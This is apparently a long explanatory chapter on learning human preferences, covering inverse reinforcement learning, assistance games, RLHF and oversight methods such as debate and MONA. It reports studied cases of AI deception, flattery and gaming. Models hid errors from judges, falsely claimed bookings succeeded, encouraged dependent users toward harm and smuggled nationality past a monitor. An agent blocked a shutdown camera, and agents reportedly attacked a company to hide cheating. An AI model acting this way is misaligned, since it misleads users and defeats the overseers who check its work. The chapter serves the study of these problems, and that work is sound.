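$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

where Q(a) is the value of the action, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones, and the sum covers every action available. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very large β the person always picks the best. The method then goes as follows:

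1. Guess a reward.
2. Work out the value of every action the person could have taken.
3. Use the formula to calculate how probable the person's actual choices were.
4. Change the reward so that those choices become more probable, and repeat until no change helps.

Suppose a commuter cycles to work on 80 days out of 100 and drives on the other 20. Let d be the value of cycling minus the value of driving, and set β to 1. The formula then gives a probability of cycling of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). This predicts 50 days of cycling if d is 0, 73 if d is 1 and 88 if d is 2. The best fit is d = ln 4, or about 1.39, which predicts exactly 80.

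With β set to 2, the best fit would be 0.69, because the choices determine only the product of β and d. They can't distinguish a commuter who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares a little but chooses carefully. This doesn't matter if the designer only wants to know which behaviour is better, since doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner using this formula still ranks all policies correctly when it assumes the wrong positive β.

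### The smoker who may want to stop

The same 80 days also fit a β of −1 and a gap of −1.39. On that reading, the commuter would rather drive but usually picks the option they like less. This is implausible for a commuter, but people do sometimes act against their own wishes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

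Suppose this person takes 95 out of 100 opportunities to smoke. With β at 1, smoking must have an advantage of ln 19, or about 2.94 points, at the moment of choice. The smoker may value smoking that much more than not smoking, or may prefer not smoking by 2.06 points but have a craving that adds 5 points to the appeal of each cigarette. Both explanations predict the same rate of smoking, so watching another thousand opportunities of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. An assistant acting on the first explanation would order more cigarettes, while one acting on the second would help keep them out of the house.

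The same behaviour fits many combinations of a reward and a way of pursuing it, which is known as the identification problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Someone who knows nothing about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward, even from a perfect record of a person's behaviour. Whatever policy a system adopts without knowing more, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

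Scientists facing several explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Take the shortest program that reproduces everything the smoker does. A few more lines turn it into any of these explanations:

- The smoker wants nothing and follows the program regardless.
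- The smoker wants only to do whatever the program specifies, and always succeeds.
- The smoker wants to avoid doing whatever the program specifies, and always fails.

Any complete explanation has to reproduce the behaviour too, so none can be much shorter than these absurd ones. A sensible explanation would also need details of the smoker's biases. Irrelevant numbers people have just seen, for instance, change how much they will pay for something, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible explanation is probably longer, though they argue for this part only informally.

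One can object that if desires and biases produce the behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to reproduce it. The argument also seems to prove too much. A physicist could "explain" the universe with an empty beginning and a single law that lists every later event, yet physicists still find simplicity useful. This is a good objection to the claim that sensible explanations must be longer.

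It doesn't deal with sign reversals, however. If we reverse every reward in the sensible explanation and make the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, but the smoker's inferred preferences are all reversed. This would be harmless in physics, where only the predictions matter, but a system that will maximise the inferred reward needs the right sign.

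### Assumptions about people and other kinds of evidence

The very modest assumption that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite is enough to fix the sign. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this sort. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot be derived from any amount of observation.

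Evans and colleagues tried adding a specific theory of temptation, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Someone who discounts this way takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's \$110 feels like \$55. Offered \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31, the same person prefers to wait for the \$110, because 110/32 is more than 100/31, but switches to the \$100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Evans and colleagues applied the theory to a simulated walker who sets off towards a vegetarian café but can be tempted into a doughnut shop on the way. In three walks, the walker ended up with doughnuts twice and at the café once. A method that treats lapses as random error infers a preference for doughnuts. Their method counted the walker's routes as evidence of a preference for the café, though it gave that preference only a 59% probability.

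They also asked 120 people to explain walks like these. When the walker had previously favoured the café, people rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible reason for choosing the doughnuts. This result suggests that the theory captures an assumption people share, but can't show that the assumption is true of any particular smoker.

Better models of irrationality seem to help with inferring rewards more generally. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which modelling people's systematic mistakes gave a better inferred reward than assuming they were perfectly rational.

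Other evidence can also narrow the possibilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that observing several less skilled people alongside an expert can rule out many reward functions that would fit the expert alone. Response times are also informative. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the finding that people choose faster when their preference is strong, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that response times helped predict choices between earlier and later rewards. But a smoker may reach for a cigarette instantly out of habit, so a fast choice is better evidence of a strong urge than of a choice the smoker is glad to make.

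A system can also intervene. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider people who learn from experience but misperceive it. For example, a diner at a restaurant where 40% of meals are good might remember every good meal correctly but half the bad ones as good. The diner would then remember 70% of the meals as good (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). A diner with an accurate memory, at a restaurant where 70% of meals really are good, would choose in exactly the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody can distinguish two such people by watching their actions alone, for however long.

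Suppose the restaurant deliberately serves a run of bad meals. The accurate diner stops coming, but a diner with confirmation bias, who discounts bad meals at places they already believe are good, keeps coming back. A long enough run therefore distinguishes the two. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on what the diner already believes. For example, a diner who overlooks some good meals but notices every bad one reacts to the run as an accurate diner would. The restaurant also has to serve the bad meals, which limits how often anyone would want an adviser to use this method.

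### Small mistakes in the assumptions

No model of people is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that the standard methods can infer the wrong reward if they assume the wrong discount factor or the wrong effects of actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. They had supposed in the 2022 paper that a small error would lead to a similar reward.

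Suppose, for example, that a reward includes a bonus of 98 for entering a room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the penalty counts for 98 on entry, so the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. An observer who assumes 0.98 therefore can't tell whether they belong in the reward. If the person's real discount factor is 0.99, the penalty counts for 99 and the room has a net value of −1. Multiplying both amounts by a hundred lowers that value to −100, enough to outweigh whatever the person actually cares about, even though the assumed discount factor is still off by only 0.01.

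This is a worst case. A learner that avoided needlessly large rewards would leave out the bonus and the charge. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards may remove some of these failures, provided the true reward is still allowed. A finite record of someone's choices always contains some error, and they also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They advise using the method cautiously and examining the rewards it produces.

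Checking the reward against data is difficult. Skalse and Abate note that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close in value and still rank all policies in opposite orders. If one gives 0.01 for a safe trip and the other gives −0.01, they differ by only 0.02, but a system trained on the second avoids safe trips.

The average error can also be tiny because the data rarely include the action that the reward misjudges. Suppose an inferred reward for driving is exact on 999 of 1,000 recorded trips but overrates the other one, a short cut along a railway line, by 50 points. Its average error is 0.05. If ordinary trips score at most 10 and the short cut's true score is −30, the inferred reward gives the short cut 20, and a system trained on that reward will take the railway every time. As in the shop example, training moves the system away from the recorded behavior on which the reward looked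 accurate.

### Staying unsure of the goal

Both problems are worse when a system infers a reward once and then pursues it with full confidence. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows the goal at the start. The assistant keeps track of how likely each possible goal is while it works.

Suppose a wall needs ten blocks, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance the person wants brick and a 40% chance they want wood. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Laying ten bricks immediately has an expected score of 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2. If the assistant waits for the person to lay the first block and then copies the material, the wall scores 10. The assistant therefore has a reason to watch or ask, even without a bonus for doing so. It also gains nothing by convincing the person that a wrong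 wall is right, because the score depends on what the person really wanted, not on a rating.

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. The paper's algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible plans. A standard algorithm that had to learn to predict and act at the same time built almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong and lost points.

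Training also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models with the recordings. Models that built nearly as well as possible predicted real people poorly and finished houses far too quickly. The best simulated builder combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. The table gives results with that builder, which completed about 90% of each house or slightly more in every case.

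| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one wrong block, the assistant would often remove other wrong ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained by full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game, so the experiment can't show which is better.

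The assistant had to discover which house the person wanted, but the designers had already defined success by scoring every block against the blueprint. For a chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting descriptions of many tasks and having one language model play the user. Another model would judge whether the assistant completed the task, so the result would depend on that model's judgment.

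Uncertainty also helps only if the possibilities the assistant considers include the true one. An assistant whose model of people left out cravings would watch the smoker and grow steadily more certain that the smoker wanted to smoke.

### When the system changes what people want

Suppose the smoker's assistant does know that the smoker wants to quit. It could help, which is slow and often fails, or it could gradually persuade the smoker that smoking is fine. The smoker might be content a year later either way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case about food, in which an assistant trained to maximise a user's future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead of helping her eat better.

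Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. Doing nothing scores 0, while three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken when he gives it, will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three rounds ahead. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

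Planning only one round ahead would protect Bob, but it encourages clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. So Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count and found a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
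| The person's at the start | The person can't change their mind |
| The person's, as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone develop further |
| The person's at each moment, with any influence on it forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, with no thought for later | The system ignores delayed harm |
| That of one version of the person, chosen by the designer | The designer has to justify the choice |
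| That of every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

Relying on the person's judgement at the start can also push them to change, even though it may seem the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition urges him to become one. He does and hates it, but the system keeps urging him on because his original self would have wanted it to.

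The last rule in the table allows a change only if every version of the person is at least as satisfied with the result as with no system. This would stop the system from converting Bob, but it would also stop an assistant from helping the smoker quit if any possible version of the smoker would rather keep smoking. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers alone aren't enough to determine which changes are good, because Bob's numbers could also describe a case in which the change was welcome. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. A tutor or therapist can't avoid all influence, because part of the job is to change how people think.

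## Using human judgement as the criterion

The smoker could read two pieces of advice about cigarettes and say which is better, even though the smoker's purchases don't show whether they want to quit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on comparisons like this. Judging is easier for people than writing a reward, and it doesn't require a long record of their behaviour. But the judgements have to be good, because a mistaken approval rewards the system as much as a deserved one.

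### From comparisons to a trained policy

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. Developers collect many such choices from many people.
2. The developers train a reward model to predict the choices. It takes a prompt and a response and produces a number.
3. They use that number as the reward in the training loop, which makes high-scoring responses more common.

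Step 2 needs a rule connecting numbers to choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person prefers response A to response B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where the two r's are the responses' rewards. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has 0.7, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is about 69%. (This is the commuter's formula again, with two responses in place of cycling and driving.) If the person in fact chose B, the reward model had given that choice only a 31% chance, so training lowers A's number a little and raises B's. After many thousands of corrections like this, the reward model can score responses that nobody has judged.

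Adding 10 to every reward would change neither these probabilities nor which response is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) cites a proof that unlimited comparisons determine everything about the total reward except such an added constant, provided the judge follows the formula and sees everything that happened. In that ideal case, comparisons are enough to identify the best policy.

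This method removed the need to write the criterion down. Few people could state a formula for a good chapter of a novel, but most readers can say which of two chapters they prefer. They can do this without knowing how to write one, so the system can become better at the task than its judges, which is hard to achieve by copying them. Feedback is also more timely, because a reward model can score responses far faster than people can read them. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed extending the method to jobs as complex as running a business. Their proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Wentworth disputes the second assumption in the case of refrigerators.

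A reward model is still a proxy, and training can exploit it. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a reward model for an Atari video game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. The usual remedy is to keep collecting judgements while the agent trains, so that people can mark down new tricks, but this only works for tricks they notice.

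### When the judge sees only part of the work

Someone who judges an AI agent usually sees only a summary or a log, which leaves out much of what the agent did. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the judge reads the log. The assistant can add a short command that discards error messages, so the log doesn't show when an installation fails.

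Some invented numbers show why training can favour this. Say that a working installation is worth 6 points to the user, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. A judge who finds no mention of the installation in the log has to guess what happened. If the judge thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant never tried, the empty log looks worth

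$$0.25 \times (-5) + 0.75 \times 0 = -1.25$$

Hiding the error therefore raises the judge's score from −4 to −1.25, while the true value falls from −4 to −5. Hiding it lowers the score only if the judge thinks there is more than an 80% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure.

A very suspicious judge causes a different problem. Some installations print nothing when they succeed, and a judge who takes silence for laziness will mark them down. The assistant then learns to print long logs that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with an adviser describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. They call the hidden error deceptive inflation. They prove that if RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, then compared with a truly best policy that RLHF passed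 over, it must show one of these faults or both. (The proof assumes that what the judge sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise.)

One fix is to tell the learning algorithm what the judge could see and probably concluded from it. In four small tests with a simulated judge, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The modified version found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. To use this method, a developer would need to know what a judge would believe after seeing each possible log, which is difficult. But if those beliefs are enough to determine the reward, a small error in describing them causes only a small error in the result. There is no similar guarantee for errors in the discount factor when rewards are inferred from behaviour.

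*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of deception in a language model. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ratings from simulated users. Some users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

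That model is now very old, and the users were other language models. But the incentive hasn't gone away with better models. In the July 2026 incident described earlier, OpenAI's agents reportedly attacked another company to hide that they had cheated.

### When the judge cannot check the work

A judge can also read every word of an answer and still not know whether it is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this worse. They used two tasks with known answers, programming problems and questions about long stories. They had 35 people judge the answers about the stories and 10 students judge the programs. Judges had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

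Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them, and people accepted far more of the wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
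| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

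This study, which many people cite as proof that RLHF teaches models to mislead, had serious problems in its set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story. They received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The model in training did receive the story, but the code cut it off so early that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to be right and can learn little except how to be persuasive. In the programming task, the code also cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

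Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, with whole stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The first author of the original study told them that cutting the stories was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information to check arguments against.

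The criticism also has limits, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges or re-examine the other two set-ups. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often, which fits both accounts. Most likely, training reinforces whatever wins approval, and correct answers win it when the model can find them and the reward model has the means to recognise them. The 2024 figures come from a case where neither condition held, so they are probably weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are better evidence about work at the edge of a system's ability, where the system often can't find the answer and the judge can't check it.

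### When the judge enjoys a bad answer

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and they point out that it has already occurred in products trained on user ratings. Users who click a thumbs-up lack the reason to be accurate that Wen and colleagues' paid judges had, and may simply have liked the answer.

Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users who talked to a chatbot as they would to a therapist. Some wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. At first the model gave sensible advice in almost every case. Within a few rounds of training it was encouraging these users, and it became more extreme as training continued.

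Most real people don't rate advice this way, so the researchers ran the experiment again with a mixed population. They gave each user a background that implied either independence or a tendency to depend on the chatbot and believe it. Only the dependent users rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them and encourage them, while it gave everyone else proper advice. This earned more reward than encouraging everybody, which would have put off the other 98%. A developer could miss the problem, because a random sample of a hundred conversations might contain only two bad ones, or none.

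Mixing ordinary safety training into the process reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but in some cases the trained model then learned subtler ways to manipulate people. The experiments were simulations in which the researchers deliberately included cues about each user's character, so they show that training can produce targeting, but not how often it does.

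A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

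When OpenAI tested the model before release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. A few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. None of the evaluations measured flattery, and OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test rather than the testers' impressions. The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users were pleased, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please them. An independent check has to use some other kind of judgement, and the testers' unease was the only one available.

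This is better evidence than a simulation because it happened in a product people were using. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### What users approve of and what they regret

If users reward harmful answers, their ratings of ordinary conversations should show it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. The aim was to find out how often a conversation could lead to what the paper calls disempowerment, where someone ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values.

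A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether the conversation could have disempowered the person. They rated three kinds on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information |
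| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions, in different parts of life, to the assistant |

A small model first screened out conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

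Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Usually, the user looked for confirmation of an idea, the assistant supplied it, and the user built on it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

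To study approval, they used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had happened. In the December sample, about 0.018% of conversations showed a person acting against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant wrote, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them and they wished they hadn't sent it. In the rated set, conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements got far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But conversations in which people had come to hold false beliefs got more thumbs-up ratings than average, and most of those people still held the beliefs.

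Because of this difference, a later rating can catch a message that the sender regrets but not a false belief that the person still holds. The low ratings are limited evidence, however, because the classifier often identified a harmful action by the person's regret, and someone who has just written that they regret taking the advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up.

The higher approval is also only a correlation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Perhaps people who are lonely or in distress give more thumbs-up ratings whatever the assistant says, and also have more of the conversations that the classifier flags. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so the topic alone probably doesn't explain it, but people who ask about the same topic can still differ in this way. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't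 show which reply a user liked, and they come only from people who chose to rate. An experiment that randomly assigned people to different styles of answer and followed them for some months could settle much of this.

The researchers ran one experiment, on a reward model trained on preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best answer from larger and larger subsets of the 32. If the reward model favoured disempowering answers as users appear to, it should have picked them more often as the subsets grew, but the rate changed little. So a modern reward model seems to favour disempowering answers less than users do, but it didn't correct the problem either. The model that classified answers as disempowering or harmless sometimes classified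 similar answers differently for no apparent reason, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

### Giving the judge help

Judgement would be a safe criterion if the judge always had more information about the work than the system. Greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee this. A system that has to paint an original picture can cheat by copying an existing one, but even a much cleverer expert would have to compare the picture with every other picture ever made to be sure it was original. A record of what the system looked at would reveal the copying if it had looked the picture up, but no such record would exist if it had memorised the picture during training.

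As AI systems become more capable, people will need help judging their work. Leike and colleagues proposed using other AI systems to provide that help, in a scheme called recursive reward modelling. People first use RLHF to train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task, so they can train a more capable system, which can help them judge a still harder one. For example, to train a system to write novels, they would first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how each character develops, because people could judge each of these tasks without reading many novels.

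The scheme works only if each helper's job is easier than the job it helps to judge, and if the list of jobs is complete. If nobody checks whether the dialogue is believable, training may let it get worse in exchange for gains in what the helpers do measure. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose the list and another look for what it leaves out. They leave open whether mistakes build up from one stage to the next. If each stage kept 95% of the good judgement of the one before, ten stages would keep about 60%. But a stage might correct earlier mistakes, for instance by using several assistants that check one another.

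As one example, they expected that an AI reviewer could help people judge an AI researcher's papers, because reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Kirgis and colleagues provided a rough test of this in 2026 when they tried AI reviewers on two papers. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but rated a fatal one as minor. A person who relied on such a reviewer would have known about the fatal fault but might still have misjudged the paper. Two papers can't settle the matter, but they suggest that finding faults is easier to hand over to AI than judging how serious they are.

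In debate, a related approach, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The hope is that false claims are risky to make because the opponent gains by exposing them, and that the judge can understand a flaw once it is pointed out, even without being able to find it alone. The same reasoning applies to the security hole, which can be demonstrated in moments even though it takes weeks to find.

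Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded the research organisation Ought, described experiments along these lines that used people instead of AI systems. Two participants read a long article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. One tried to answer questions about the article honestly, and the other tried to trick a judge who hadn't read it. Asked whether the project could have worked, one answered that the approach had fundamental problems and the other that it would have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it, and both answers sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the article.

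The judge could then ask smaller questions, such as what the best argument for one of the answers was. That argument was that a television programme had built a boat from the material. The judge could next ask whether the presenters thought it would work at full size. The two participants answered with different quotations from the article, and in one of them the presenters doubted it. The judge could compare these quotations without understanding the project. Stuhlmüller calls the method factored evaluation. At the time of the talk, Ought was still working out which kinds of question the method could handle.

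The chain of questions ended in a passage of text that the judge could check. Wen and colleagues' reward models had nothing comparable to check, and could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. A debate would probably fail in the same way if the judge had nothing to check the arguments against. This is a particular worry for a question like whether to have laser eye surgery, Stuhlmüller's example of what the method should eventually handle. A judge can look up the rate of complications in a clinical trial, but not how much this patient would mind dry eyes for ten years. Two debaters could argue about that at length without either making a claim that the other can refute.

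### Rewarding each step by its prospects

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that doesn't require the judge to spot bad behaviour at all. Their concern is with tricks that take more than one step, where an early action looks harmless and makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds these because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") removes that credit. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, and that estimate takes the place of the later rewards:

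$$\text{ordinary training: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

Here r is the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor and a is the overseer's approval. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer at the time.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned up to one point for correct tests, and up to one more if the program passed them. For example, simple tests might earn 1 and let a poor program earn another 1, while thorough tests earn 1 and leave the model with 0.6 for its program. Ordinary training compares the totals, 2 and 1.6, and so favours simple tests. At the test-writing step, MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are both 1, so it gives the model no reason to make them easier. Both methods used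 the same rewards, and the results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any program would pass, and it scored high on its own tests but badly on a separate, better set. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones.

In a second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The data was constructed so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model stopped setting off the monitor but still used nationality by conveying it through the tone of the text. For instance, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt. Under MONA, its decisions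 didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, but the MONA agent did not. The overseer's forecasts were useful even when quite noisy, although with noisier forecasts the agent had to plan more than one step ahead to do well.

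For this to work, the approval must be foresight feedback, a judgement given before anyone knows the consequences. The problem returns if the overseer gives hindsight feedback, after the consequences are visible. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by replacing the overseer's opinion of each rewritten loan application with the result of an actual decision by a separate model, which they no longer trained. The first model soon learned to signal nationality to the second model too.

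MONA also prevents systems from learning some good strategies. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to the best players in the world but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. In Go this is a pure loss, because the rules define winning and a surprising move that wins is a good move. In a task with a doubtful reward, a surprising strategy with a high score may be either a discovery or a trick, and using MONA to avoid the tricks means losing the discoveries too.

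MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. A flattering answer gets a thumbs-up immediately, so MONA would reinforce it just as ordinary training does. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected result. Developers can choose how much work counts as one step, and Farquhar and colleagues advise including as much as the overseer can judge accurately. They tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, with only two steps per task. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and for current systems they recommend better monitoring instead.

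MONA is weakest against delayed harm that nobody expects. If the overseer of an AI shop manager thinks that yearly roof inspections are a waste of money, MONA will teach the manager to cancel them. When the roof leaks three years later, the cost of the flood can't count against that decision, because MONA keeps such later results out of the reward. To prevent this, the overseer would already have to know about leaking roofs, perhaps from the history of other shops.

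## Written rubrics scored by a model

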